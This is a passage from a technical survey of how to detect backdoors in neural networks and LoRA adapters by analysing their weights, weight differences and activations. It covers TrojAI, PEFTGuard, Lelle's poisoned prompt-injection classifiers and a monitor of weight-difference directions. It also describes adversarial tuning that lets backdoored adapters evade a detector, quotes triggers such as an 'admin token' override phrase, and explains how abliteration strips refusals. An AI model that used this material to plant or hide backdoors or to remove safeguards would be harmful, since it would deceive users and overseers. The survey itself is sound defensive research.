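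A modern network has too many weights for this to work directly, so the method first discards most of them. It trains a trial classifier on each matrix alone and keeps the 25 matrices whose classifiers do best on held-out models. Without this step, a token table with 20 million weights could crowd out a layer with 64, even if the small layer were more informative. The method then computes an AUC for each weight in the chosen matrices and keeps the 1,000 weights whose AUC is furthest from 0.5. An AUC of 0.1 is as useful as one of 0.9, because it means the weight is reliably lower in poisoned models.

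When the models share a base, the method also subtracts the base weights. This helps because the next step divides each matrix by its standard deviation, which after subtraction reflects the size of the fine-tuning changes rather than the scale of the base model. Without that division, subtraction would make no difference to a linear classifier, since it shifts every model by the same amount. Leaving out the subtraction lowered the AUC from 0.96 to 0.90 in an object-detection round and from 0.97 to 0.90 in a question-answering round.

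Huster and colleagues then tested sorting on models from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, which started from random weights, and on models from round 11 of TrojAI, which started from pretrained weights.

| Models | Starting weights | AUC unsorted | AUC sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, small convolutional network | random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| 10 kinds of object, ResNet18 | random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
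| 100 kinds of object, ResNet18 | random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs, vision transformer | random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Round 11, MobileNet | pretrained | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Round 11, ResNet | pretrained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Round 11, vision transformer | pretrained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

These results are mostly what we would expect from permutation symmetry. Sorting made the detector work when neurons had no common order, and made it somewhat worse when they did. The exception is the ResNet18 with 100 classes, where the detector was already perfect without sorting. The unsorted detector also did well on TrojAI's game-playing models, although they too started from random weights. Perhaps poisoning sometimes shifts many weights of a matrix in the same direction, in which case their order would hardly matter.

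Sorting also helped with unfamiliar triggers. The team trained 400 small models to classify pictures of clothing, some clean and the rest poisoned with either a checkerboard or a watermark trigger. They then trained each detector on only one of the triggers and tested it on models with the other. Across the four combinations of trigger and architecture, the AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00 with sorting and between 0.45 and 0.63 without it. However, the classifiers all shared a task and a training procedure, so only the trigger was new.

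### TrojAI's sealed tests

The largest body of evidence comes from TrojAI. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced the programme in 2019 and started it in 2020. The evaluators produced 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from tiny malware classifiers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

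Most rounds had three sets of models. Teams used the labelled training set to build a detector, packaged it as a self-contained program, and sent it to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which ran it on a hidden test set. During the run, the program had no internet access and nobody could inspect a difficult model. Teams could submit a new version roughly every 12 hours, so they might have fitted their detectors to the test set by trial and error. A third set, the holdout, let the evaluators check for this.

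These precautions make TrojAI's scores more credible than those from a team that evaluates its own detector. The table compares the main detectors that learned from weights, using figures from Reese and colleagues and from Huster and colleagues. The last column shows the best competing entry on the public leaderboard, whatever its method, as Huster and colleagues recorded it.

| Round | Linear classifier | Order-ignoring network | ICSI layer statistics | Best other entry |
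|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9: language tasks | – | 0.77 | – | – |
| 10: object detection | 0.96 | 0.88 | – | 0.96 |
| 11: image classification | 0.99 | 0.68 | – | 0.96 |
| 12: PDF malware | – | 0.67 (histograms), 0.80 (raw weights) | 0.99 | – |
| 13: object detection | 0.52 | – | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 14: game playing | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 15: question answering | 0.97 | – | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 16: game playing | 0.89 | – | 0.95 | 1.00 |

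The order-ignoring networks did worse than the simpler methods in every round where the table allows a comparison. Ignoring the order of neurons cannot be the whole reason, because a version of the linear classifier that sorted its weights, and so also discarded their order, scored 0.93 in round 11, against 0.68 for the order-ignoring network. That version used neither a base model nor normalisation. The SRI team's networks also ignored the order of the layers, so that they could handle unfamiliar architectures. The team suspects that treating layer order as irrelevant was too strong an assumption, and that its histograms left out too much.

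In round 12, replacing the histograms with raw weights raised the AUC from 0.67 to 0.80. The ICSI team's hand-chosen statistics, computed layer by layer, scored 0.99 in the same round. The gain shows only that raw weights beat one particular set of histograms, though the SRI team took it as a promising sign that a network can learn better signatures than people design by hand.

AUC also doesn't measure whether a detector's probabilities are accurate, which matters to anyone who has to judge a single model. TrojAI originally used cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Lower is better, and a detector that always answers "50%" scores 0.69. In round 16 the linear classifier ranked the models fairly well, with an AUC of 0.89, but its cross-entropy was 0.69, so by this measure its probabilities were no better than a constant 50%. In round 13 its cross-entropy was 1.14, much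 worse than a constant 50%. TrojAI later made AUC its main measure, partly because teams were spending so much time adjusting their probabilities.

### When the examples do not match

The linear classifier probably failed in round 13 more because of the choice of examples than because of the weights. The test models in that round differed from the training models and had different triggers. According to Huster and colleagues, the only entry with an AUC above 0.8 used a form of trigger inversion, which depends less on examples of past attacks.

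The evaluators looked for the same problem in three early image-classification rounds by running each round's detectors on the other rounds' models. Reese and colleagues report that one team's entry did well in round 3 but poorly on the models from rounds 2 and 4. Another team improved with experience, and its round 4 entries also did well on round 2 and tolerably on round 3. All three rounds involved classifying images of artificial traffic signs, so a fairly small change between rounds was enough to produce the poor results.

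Some detectors also memorised their examples. In round 4, three successive entries from one team scored very well on the training models but poorly on the hidden test and holdout sets. The team's next entry did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and it beat the round's target. The evaluators found no sign that teams had fitted their detectors to the test set, since test and holdout scores were similar. This analysis did not separate weight scans from trigger inversion, so it describes TrojAI's detectors in general.

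A later experiment tested detectors on weaker backdoors, which did not work every time. For question-answering models, the detectors' AUC fell by less than 0.05 in the median case. For large language models, the evaluators tested the four leading entries, all of which had scored 1.0 in the competition. The entries' scores on the weaker backdoors varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. The original test had contained only 12 models, too few for a perfect score to mean much. Not all of these detectors were weight scans.

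Across the programme, Reese and colleagues found that many detectors still worked well when the architecture and source data changed, but were very sensitive to the learning rate, the number of passes through the training data and the type of trigger. A defender preparing examples has to guess all three, because the attacker chooses them.

### Why detection gets worse on large models

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast, needs little compute, and works best on smaller models when reference sets are available. In their account, it is much less effective on large, complex architectures, where the signs of a backdoor are no longer statistically significant. They also found backdoors easier to detect in fine-tuned models than in models trained from scratch, because a detector can examine how the weights changed from the base model. More examples might help if the detectors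 lacked suitable ones, but if backdoors are simply harder to detect in larger models, the method has little promise for language models.

The ICSI team offers a possible explanation for the decline it saw as models grew. A small network must change a few weights a lot to learn a trigger, whereas a large one can change many weights slightly. But the team warns that the models also differed in architecture, and that some architectures may show backdoors more clearly than others.

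Model size alone does not explain the scores across rounds. The ICSI statistics scored 0.99 in the three rounds with the smallest models, whose files averaged between 0.2 and 8 megabytes (each round's storage divided by its number of models). But they also scored 0.95 on question-answering models averaging about 570 megabytes, and only 0.72 on network-traffic classifiers averaging about 60 megabytes. The linear classifier scored 0.97 on the same question-answering models using no more than 1,000 selected weights from each. Those models had a known base, which made the task easier, but any dilution in them clearly did not prevent detection.

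A second explanation is spare capacity, which depends on a model's size relative to its task. On this view, if the main task uses all of a network's weights, learning a backdoor has to disturb some of them, whereas in an oversized network the backdoor can sit in weights that are hardly used. Two results fit this idea. On question answering, the linear classifier did better on two smaller language models, Electra and DistilBERT, than on the more complex RoBERTa. With unsorted weights, it also did better on ResNet18 models trained on 100 classes than on those trained on only ten.

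Neither result is strong. The three language models differ in more than capacity, and the gap between the ResNet18 models disappeared when the weights were sorted. The clothing classifiers do not fit the pattern. Huster and colleagues describe the convolutional network as having more capacity, yet the detector using sorted weights scored 0.97 on that network and 0.83 on the simpler one when generalising from the watermark to the checkerboard. A proper test would keep the architecture fixed, vary the difficulty of the task, and provide plenty of examples each time. The TrojAI studies of capacity measured how networks respond to inputs, so they do not test this explanation for weight scans.

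The evidence is best for the third explanation, a shortage of suitable examples. In round 9, the linear classifier had only about 23 training models for each combination of task and architecture, and many of the resulting detectors did poorly. Huster and colleagues at least tripled the number by adding the models from the test set. On the holdout, every detector then reached an AUC of at least 0.6, and the average was 0.77. Huster and colleagues estimate that the method generally needs about 50 training models, although 20 were enough for the clothing classifiers.

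This requirement arises partly because some weights can separate the examples by chance. Suppose each model has 100 million weights that vary at random, and the detector learns from 12 clean and 11 poisoned models. The probability that a given weight is higher in all the poisoned models than in any clean one, or lower in all of them, is 2 in 1,352,078. About 150 weights would therefore separate the examples perfectly by chance, and the method would select them. With 25 examples of each kind, the expected number of such weights falls to about 0.000002. Real weights are not independent, so these figures are only a guide.

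The same calculation suggests that model size need not be a great obstacle. With 23 examples, a model with one million weights would have one or two lucky weights. A model 100 times larger would have as few with only 30 examples. This assumes that the backdoor strongly affects at least some weights, and weaker effects would require more examples.

Even with more examples, an average AUC of 0.77 leaves many errors, so something else made round 9 difficult. The examples must also be the right kind. Rounds 13 and 15 both provided about 40 training models per architecture, but the linear classifier scored 0.52 in one round and 0.97 in the other.

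In TrojAI, larger models usually came with fewer examples. The early image rounds each provided 1,000 or more training models, while the two detection rounds for large language models provided 12 and 11. This was partly because the organisers wanted detectors that could work with less data, and partly because training the models took so much computing time. Even one of the simpler image classifiers took 5 to 10 hours to train on a high-end graphics processor. The poor results on large models may therefore be due as much to the shortage of examples as to any property of the models, and the programme's data cannot separate the two.

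## Why do backdoored adapters stand out, and when do they stop?

Adapters avoid several problems that detectors have with whole models. An adapter is already a weight difference, and adapters trained on the same base model keep their neurons in the same order. They are also small and take little compute to train, so a defender can make hundreds of labelled examples instead of the dozen or so in each TrojAI detection round for large language models.

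Poisoned examples also make up a larger share of an adapter's training data than of a base model's. Lelle's prompt-injection adapters learned from about 570 examples, of which 25, or roughly 4%, were poisoned. The same 25 would be a negligible fraction of the billions of words in a base model's training text.

### A classifier that reads the whole adapter

Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, trained a neural network to recognise backdoored adapters, using 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters that they made themselves. The detector first multiplies the thin matrices B and A together, so that adapters of any rank have the same shape. It does this for two weight matrices in every layer and stacks the results. For Llama-2-7B, the stack contains 64 matrices of 4,096 × 4,096, or more than a billion numbers, which the network condenses before it classifies the adapter.

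On Llama-2-7B, the detector's accuracy was between 98% and 100% for all eleven combinations of dataset and attack. On one of the harder datasets, it reached 97% when trained on only 100 adapters and 100% when trained on 200.

In those tests the detector had trained on the same kind of attack it was tested on. Sun and colleagues then took four kinds of trigger (a fixed sentence, a rare word, an unusual sentence structure and a biblical style), trained a detector on each, and tested it on the other three. In 11 of the 12 cases accuracy fell to between 50% and 64%, where random guessing would score 50%. In the remaining case, the detector trained on sentence structure recognised the biblical style with 95% accuracy.

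The AUCs in the 11 bad cases were better, between 0.66 and 0.97. The detectors often still ranked backdoored adapters as more suspicious than clean ones, but their thresholds were wrong, and an inspector who doesn't know the attack can't tell how to correct them. Training on three attacks at once, with some changes to the training method, raised accuracy on the fourth to between 90% and 95%. A defender with examples of several attacks is therefore much better off than one with examples of only one.

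A detector trained on ordinary LoRA adapters had an AUC of 0.000 on adapters trained with AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the rank during training. It scored every backdoored adapter as less suspicious than every clean one. The pattern it had learned still separated the two groups, but in reverse, so that pattern can't be a general sign of backdoors.

Sun and colleagues also let an attacker train a copy of the detector and adjust a backdoored adapter's weights until the copy no longer flagged it. At one setting, 65% of the adjusted adapters got past the real detector. Their accuracy on clean inputs stayed at 97%, and the backdoor worked on 79% of triggered inputs on average, down from almost 100%. At stronger settings every adapter got past, but the backdoor worked less than half the time. Sun and colleagues say that evading the detector considerably weakens the attack, but a backdoor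 that works on 79% of triggered inputs would still be good enough for many purposes.

### Twenty numbers per adapter

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues reduce each adapter to 20 numbers. They look only at the 21st layer's attention block, the part of the layer that moves information between tokens. For each of the block's four matrices (query, key, value and output), they compute five statistics of the weight difference.

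Four of the five come from the singular values. The table compares two weight differences, one with singular values (5, 1, 1, 1) and one with (2, 2, 2, 2). Both sets add up to 8.

| Statistic | (5, 1, 1, 1) | (2, 2, 2, 2) | If every weight doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 5 | 2 | doubles |
| Overall (Frobenius) norm | 5.29 | 4 | doubles |
| Share of the largest value | 0.625 | 0.25 | no change |
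| Entropy | 1.07 | 1.39 | no change |

The share is 5/8 in the first case and 2/8 in the second. The first entropy is −(0.625 log 0.625 + 3 × 0.125 log 0.125) = 0.29 + 0.78 = 1.07. The second, with four equal shares, is log 4 = 1.39.

The fifth statistic, kurtosis, is calculated from the matrix entries and measures how much a few extreme entries dominate. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. Five 1s and five −1s have a kurtosis of only 1, while nine zeros and a single 10 have a kurtosis of 8.1. Doubling every weight also leaves kurtosis unchanged. Two of the five statistics therefore measure the size of an update, and the other three measure its shape.

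The method computes five statistics for each of four matrices, standardises each of the 20 numbers against the training adapters, and feeds them all to a logistic regression. The threshold lies a quarter of the way from the highest clean score to the lowest poisoned score in a validation set. If those scores were 0.2 and 0.8, the threshold would be 0.35.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues calibrated a separate detector for each of three model families, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. The 400 clean calibration adapters came from eight datasets, 50 from each, and covered tasks such as following instructions, solving maths problems and writing code. The 100 poisoned adapters had between 1% and 5% of their training examples poisoned. Half used the rare token "cf" as the trigger, and half used the phrase "Important update:". The test used 50 new clean and 50 new poisoned adapters per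 family, and the detectors classified all 300 correctly.

No single statistic did as well. The next table gives each statistic's AUC on the calibration adapters, averaged over the four matrices. An AUC of 0.3 counts as 0.7, because the direction of the difference does not matter.

| Statistic | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Overall norm | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
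| Share of the largest value | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Entropy | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Kurtosis | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

The three measures of shape beat the two measures of size in every family, which fits the idea that a backdoor shows up as one dominant part of the update. But the best statistic differs between families, and so do the matrices the trained detectors rely on. The Qwen detector gives the most weight to the value matrix, while the Llama detector spreads its weight over the other three.

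In the Llama adapters, the dominant part sometimes revealed the payload, a word such as "HACKED". Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues translated the main output direction of one matrix into vocabulary tokens and recorded the rank of the first token from the "HACK" family, or 21 if none appeared in the top 20. Clean adapters averaged 21. Poisoned adapters averaged 4.75 when 5% of the training data was poisoned, 9.59 at 3%, and 20.35 at 1%, so the word almost never appeared in the most lightly poisoned ones.

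### Backdoors, or the recipe that made them?

The detector's perfect score shows that it recognises new adapters made the same way as the calibration adapters. Both sets used the same two triggers, poisoning rates, rank and layer. The clean test adapters came from four of the eight datasets already used for calibration, so the test included no clean adapter for an unfamiliar task. No trainer tried to avoid detection, a limitation that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues acknowledge.

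The detector might therefore have learned something about how the poisoned adapters were made that is largely unrelated to backdoors. The benchmark's description lists the datasets used to train the clean adapters, but gives only the trigger and poisoning rate for the poisoned ones. If the poisoned adapters were all trained on one dataset, a detector could do well just by recognising that dataset. Sun and colleagues reduce this risk by drawing the training data for clean and backdoored adapters from the same source.

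The lightly poisoned adapters raise a similar doubt. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues give no attack success rates, so some of the adapters with 1% poisoned data may not have had a working backdoor. The vocabulary test rarely showed the payload in these adapters, yet the detectors made no mistakes on them. The 20 numbers may reflect a faint backdoor that the test misses, or some other trace of the training run.

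Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues describe the LoRA update in their main experiments as "applied at layer 21", which suggests that those adapters changed no other layer. A backdoor in an adapter that changes only that layer has to be in the one layer the detector scans. Public adapters usually change many layers.

A direct test would be to calibrate on adapters with the trigger "cf", then look for the trigger "Important update:" in adapters that someone else had trained with different code. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did not report such a test. Sun and colleagues' results on unfamiliar attacks suggest that accuracy would drop a lot, though perhaps less with two triggers in the calibration set than with one.

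### The same task with and without poison

Lelle's experiments come closer to isolating the effect of the poison. Every adapter learns the same prompt-injection task from the same 546 clean examples. In the main comparisons, adapters for the same base model also share their rank, trigger and training settings, and differ only in the number of poisoned examples and the random seed.

The main set consists of 4 clean and 30 poisoned adapters for the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. In each of 28 layers, an adapter changes the four attention matrices and the three matrices of the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. This makes 196 matrices in all. For each matrix, Lelle divides the norm of the update by the square root of the number of entries, which gives the typical size of an entry in the update. The weight statistic is the standard deviation of these 196 sizes,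 so it is high when an adapter changes some matrices much more than others.

Clean adapters scored between 1.024 and 1.052, and poisoned ones between 1.062 and 1.119, in units of 10⁻⁴. The AUC was 1.00, and the calculation takes less than a second on an ordinary processor. But the gap between the groups is only about 1% of the score, and there were only four clean adapters. A fifth from the same source would have a one in five chance of scoring higher than the other four, because each of the five is equally likely to be the highest.

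These results conflict with those of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. Measures of size did best here, while several measures of how strongly one direction dominates had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.64. Lelle concludes that the data decisively rule out the idea that a backdoor is one dominant direction. That seems too strong, because entropy in the feed-forward matrices had an AUC of 0.92 and was lower in the poisoned adapters, as it would be if one direction dominated.

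The choice of clean adapters may explain the disagreement. Learning to solve maths problems probably changes the weights by a different amount from learning to label film reviews. These differences would hide an increase of 1% to 3% in a mixture of eight datasets, but not when all the adapters learn one task. If this is right, Lelle's statistic would do badly on a public repository, where the tasks are mixed, but neither study tested this.

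Lelle's data also give some evidence on whether the statistic detects backdoors or the training recipe. Adapters trained with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples had no working backdoor, since the trigger got no more attacks past them than past a clean adapter. They still scored 1.060, 1.101 and 1.113, all above the highest clean score. The last two also scored above the 1.085 average for adapters trained with 20 poisoned examples, whose backdoors worked about 70% of the time.

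The statistic therefore responds to something in the training other than a working backdoor. A cautious buyer might want to know about a failed attack, since somebody tampered with the data. But harmless additions to the data might also raise the score. One way to check would be to train an adapter on the original data plus 25 examples that contain an odd phrase and the correct label, but Lelle trained all the clean adapters on the original data alone.

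### What happens at seven billion parameters

Lelle repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 7B, with 4 clean and 19 poisoned adapters. The AUC of the same statistic fell from 1.00 to 0.65. The best of the 19 statistics Lelle tried had an AUC of 0.70. At a threshold that flagged none of the clean adapters, it flagged 9 of the 19 poisoned ones.

The larger model learned the backdoor more easily than the smaller one but showed less sign of it. Fifteen poisoned examples gave an average attack success rate of 96% on the larger model and 31% on the smaller one, so weaker backdoors do not explain the drop.

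The random seed had more influence on the score than the poison did. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run. In these experiments it set the adapter's starting weights, the order of the examples, and which examples to poison. In units of 10⁻⁵, the 7B adapters scored as follows:

| Adapters | Range of scores |
|---|---|
| Seed 1, any amount of poison | 5.73 to 6.00 |
| Seed 2, any amount of poison | 6.14 to 6.38 |
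| Seed 42, any amount of poison | 6.23 to 6.42 |
| All four clean adapters | 5.78 to 6.32 |

The adapter with seed 1 and 15 poisoned examples scored 5.80, far below the highest clean score. Poisoning raised the average score by about four standard deviations of the clean adapters' scores on the 1.5B model, but by only a quarter of a standard deviation on the 7B model. Someone who downloads an adapter usually doesn't know its seed, so they can't correct for it.

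Four clean adapters are too few to estimate a standard deviation well, so these ratios are rough. The overlap is less doubtful because, as Lelle points out, more clean adapters could only widen the clean range, which already covers most of the poisoned range.

Backdoors in adapters for large models may still leave a trace. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier that reached 100% accuracy on Llama-2-7B and 99.7% on the 13-billion-parameter version, using hundreds of labelled adapters and nearly all the numbers in each one. Lelle's 19 statistics each summarise the whole file, and Lelle did not train a classifier to combine them. The trace at 7B may be a pattern across many matrices that such summaries average away. But the classifier of Sun and colleagues might have learned to recognise the training recipe rather than the backdoor, so their result does not establish that the backdoor itself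 leaves a trace.

### A different family, a different rank

On Llama 3.2 1B, the statistic that had worked on the small Qwen model had an AUC of 0.56. Four others, including the plain average of the norms, had an AUC of 1.00. Lelle suggests that the backdoor raises all the norms more evenly in Llama, perhaps because the model learned a broader trigger.

This comparison had only three clean and three poisoned adapters. A statistic unrelated to poisoning would perfectly separate two groups of three, in one direction or the other, one time in ten. Among 19 such statistics, about two would do so by chance, on average. The four perfect scores observed are not many more than that, especially as three of them come from averages of the same norms over different sets of matrices. The Llama result shows that a defender can't assume the old statistic will work, but it is weak evidence for the new ones.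 Without labelled poisoned adapters for the same base, the defender also wouldn't know which statistic to choose.

In the 20-number approach, too, adapters differed mainly by base model. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compared 2,104 adapters from their three families, using five statistics averaged over each whole adapter. Adapters for the same base resembled each other far more than they resembled adapters for other bases. Poisoning shifted the averages within each family, but poisoned adapters from different families did not form a common cluster.

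Rank is a simpler problem. Higher-rank adapters scored higher on Lelle's statistic, whether clean or poisoned:

| Rank | Clean scores (× 10⁻⁴) | Poisoned scores (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.775 to 0.813 | 0.829 to 0.855 |
| 16 | 1.024 to 1.052 | 1.062 to 1.119 |
| 32 | 1.255 to 1.281 | 1.304 to 1.343 |

A threshold of 1.052 doesn't separate clean from poisoned adapters at ranks 8 and 32, but a different threshold at each rank does. Each new rank has only three clean and three poisoned adapters, so these groups are as small as the Llama ones, but the result is more convincing because Lelle had already chosen the statistic at rank 16. The statistic also separated the adapters at rank 8 even though the backdoors there worked only 53% of the time.

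An adapter's configuration file records its rank, so an inspector can set a separate threshold for each rank. The learning rate and the number of training steps also affect the size of an update, but the configuration file normally doesn't record them, and Lelle varied neither. Sun and colleagues' classifier was less affected by differences in rank. After training only on rank-256 adapters, it was at least 96% accurate on adapters with ranks from 8 to 2,048.

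### The largest change is not the most important one

On the 1.5B model, poisoning made the feed-forward matrices grow more than the attention matrices. The gate matrices, which control how much of each block's signal passes through, grew most, by 2.9%. The down matrices, which write each block's result back into the model's running state, grew by 1.9%, and the attention matrices by 0.4% to 1.4%. An earlier version of Lelle's paper inferred from these figures that the backdoor worked through the gate matrices.

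Lelle then tested the idea by activation patching, which involves running the model. While the backdoored adapter processes triggered inputs, the experimenter replaces the output of one type of matrix, in four neighbouring layers, with the output from a clean adapter. If the attack then fails, the replaced output was necessary for the attack. Without any replacement, the attack worked on 73% of the 30 test inputs.

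| Replaced matrix | Growth under poisoning | Lowest attack success after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | 2.9% | 10% |
| Down | 1.9% | 3% |
| Value (attention) | 0.4% | 47% |

The down matrices mattered most, although the gate matrices had changed more. The strongest effects came from layers 17 to 21. The experiment used only one backdoored and one clean adapter, so the order of gate and down could differ in other pairs, but Lelle withdrew the earlier explanation. The gate matrix also does not always change the most, since the third feed-forward matrix, called up, grew more on the 7B model.

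The patching result is also relevant to the two studies that report near-perfect detection. Sun and colleagues worked mostly with adapters that changed only the query and value matrices, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues examined only attention matrices. An adapter that can also change the feed-forward matrices, like Lelle's, may keep much of its backdoor in those matrices, which these detectors don't cover. The detectors could be extended to cover them, but this would require a new set of labelled adapters.

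### Compared with testing the adapter's behaviour

Lelle compared the weight statistic with a simple behavioural test. The tester puts each of 21 phrases in front of known attacks and measures the share of attacks the classifier then passes as harmless. An adapter looks suspicious if the average share across all phrases is high, or if one phrase's share is far above the average. In a clean adapter, the best phrase was about 2 percentage points above the average. With 25 poisoned examples, it was 70 points above, getting every attack through compared with 30% for the average phrase.

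On the 1.5B adapters, this test made no errors as long as the list contained some reference to an RFC, even if it lacked the exact trigger. When Lelle removed all RFC phrases, the test missed four or five of the 30 poisoned adapters, depending on the measure. The weight statistic caught every adapter that the behavioural test missed.

The results were reversed on the 7B model, where the behavioural test, using the threshold from the smaller model, flagged all six poisoned adapters that Lelle tried and passed the one clean adapter. It also classified all four Llama adapters correctly. Lelle therefore calls the behavioural test the portable method and treats any weight statistic as needing recalibration for each base model.

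The success on Llama was partly luck. Two of the three Llama adapters had learned from the same poisoned data to react to the opening token "per" rather than to "RFC". The phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", included in the list as a nonsense control, got 85% to 90% of attacks past those two adapters. Several other phrases on the list also began with "per", so removing the RFC phrases did not hurt the result.

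A second trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", was harder to detect. It worked on 79% of attacks on average, but the 1.5B adapters that learned it reacted to almost nothing else. With that phrase and its variants removed from the list, the gap was 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031 in three poisoned adapters, and 0.029 in a clean one. The clean adapter's gap was above the 0.025 threshold, so the test would have wrongly flagged it. The average over all phrases did slightly better and flagged two of the three poisoned adapters.

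The behavioural test also depends on knowing what a successful attack looks like. An attack on a prompt-injection classifier succeeds when the classifier labels an injection harmless, but an adapter that writes free text has no such obvious error to count. A weight scan works without the right phrases or a definition of the payload, so it could be most useful against a trigger like the second one. However, Lelle reports no weight statistics for the adapters with that trigger.

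## What does the difference between a fine-tuned model and its original say?

A detector that flags an adapter as poisoned doesn't identify what the adapter was trained to do. An inspector who has the base model can look for that behaviour in the weight difference ΔW.

### Which matrices changed, and how

The simplest comparison lists how much each weight matrix changed. If a matrix did not change at all, the trainer probably froze it, and whatever the model learned during fine-tuning must be in the others.

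The size of a change reveals little about its form. Here are three changes to a 4 × 4 matrix, all with a Frobenius norm of 4:

| Change | Largest row's share of the squared norm | Singular values |
|---|---|---|
| Every entry rises by 1 | 25% | 4, 0, 0, 0 |
| One row's entries rise by 2 | 100% | 4, 0, 0, 0 |
| The four diagonal entries rise by 2 | 25% | 2, 2, 2, 2 |

If fine-tuning changes only one row of a weight matrix, the change affects only one of the matrix's outputs. In the input embedding table, each row belongs to one token, so a few changed rows point to particular words. A change with a single non-zero singular value has rank one. It depends on one direction in the input and shifts the output along one direction, even if it alters every row.

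Repeated training on one input produces a rank-one change, as Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, show. Each training step adds a correction g multiplied by the input v. Suppose the input is always (1, 2), and the corrections in two steps are (3, 0) and (1, 2):

[3, 6; 0, 0] + [1, 2; 2, 4] = [4, 8; 2, 4]

The second row of the total is half the first, so the total has rank one. If the second step's input had been (2, −1) instead, the total would have been [5, 5; 4, −2], which has rank two.

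This gives some support to the idea that a backdoor leaves one dominant part in ΔW, because a trigger is a nearly constant input that recurs throughout the poisoned examples. The argument is only approximate for a real network, because other examples contribute their own inputs and the input to a late layer shifts as earlier layers change during training.

### What ordinary edits look like

Ordinary edits also leave recognisable patterns in the weight difference. A full fine-tune usually changes nearly every matrix slightly and can spread the change over many directions. A LoRA adapter changes only the matrices its trainer chose and has low rank by design, so low rank by itself is a sign of LoRA, not of tampering.

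Merging averages the weights of several fine-tunes. If two fine-tunes of the same base are merged in equal shares, the merged model differs from the base by ½ΔW₁ + ½ΔW₂, where ΔW₁ and ΔW₂ are the two fine-tunes' own differences from the base. For two rank-16 adapters, the merged difference has rank up to 32, and each adapter contributes at half its original strength. A backdoor that was the strongest component of one adapter can therefore rank well below the strongest components of the merged difference.

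Removing refusals, which hobbyists call abliteration, can look more suspicious than a backdoor. The usual method finds a direction r in the model's running state (the list of numbers each layer reads and adds to) along which the model represents refusal. It then removes that direction from everything the layers write. For a matrix W that writes to the running state, the change is −r(rᵀW), where r has length 1. This change has rank one, and its output direction is the same in every layer.

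Unlearning, which tries to make a model forget a subject, can be done in different ways. Zhong and Raghunathan tested one model, WHP, that had undergone ordinary fine-tuning on text with altered facts to make it forget Harry Potter. Another, Zephyr-RMU, was trained to scramble its internal activations when asked about dangerous biology or hacking. In their published example for Zephyr-RMU, all the changed directions that respond to a biology question come from layers 5 and 6.

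An inspector can at least compare the form of the weight change with the uploader's description of the model. An inspector would expect a rank-one change with the same output direction in every layer from a model labelled "abliterated", but not from one described as a maths tutor.

### Watching the running model

Zhong and Raghunathan use ΔW to decide what to watch for while the suspect model runs. In each layer, the attention block's output matrix and the feed-forward block's down matrix write to the running state. The method splits each matrix's weight difference into its singular parts and keeps the 20 strongest output directions from each, for a total of 40 per layer.

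As the suspect model processes text, the monitor computes the cosine similarity between the running state at each token and each direction. The similarity is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For the direction (0.6, 0.8), a state of (4, −3) gives 0, (5, 0) gives 0.6 and (3, 4) gives 1. The monitor records the highest and lowest values for ordinary conversations and flags any input that produces a value outside that range. If ordinary conversations stay between −0.1 and 0.3, the monitor flags a prompt that reaches 0.6.

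After n − 1 ordinary prompts, the next one has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum in a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. For Llama-2-7B, the method monitors 1,160 directions across 29 layers, so 45,000 calibration conversations give a limit of about 5%. Using separate ranges for the user's and the model's tokens doubles this limit. The measured rates were much lower, probably because one odd prompt tends to fall outside many ranges at once and because the monitor allows a small margin.

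The backdoored models refuse harmful requests unless the trigger is present. Zhong and Raghunathan tested three ways of planting the backdoor: LoRA, full fine-tuning, and poisoned human feedback. The table shows how often the monitor had raised an alarm by the end of the model's reply.

| Training | Trigger | Triggered requests flagged | False positives, conversations | False positives, exam questions |
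|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | one word | 100% | 0.36% | 0.33% |
| LoRA | three words together | 100% | 0.38% | 0.20% |
| LoRA | any of three words | 67% | 0.24% | 0.33% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 0.42% | 0.39% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 100% | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| Full | one word | 100% | 0.56% | 0.12% |
| Full | two words together | 100% | 0.59% | 0.10% |
| Full | either of two words | 93% | 0.60% | 0.07% |
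| Poisoned feedback | one string | 99.8% | 0.70% | 0.26% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise these results as 93% to 100%, which leaves out the LoRA model with a rate of 67%. They attribute its low rate to two of its three trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which appeared often in the calibration conversations, so the monitor would have learned to treat them as normal. But when they retrained the model with rarer trigger words, the rate rose only to 70%, so word frequency can't be the whole explanation.

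On the models poisoned through feedback, the monitor did far better than BEAT, a method that uses only the model's replies. BEAT caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered requests at a 2% false positive rate.

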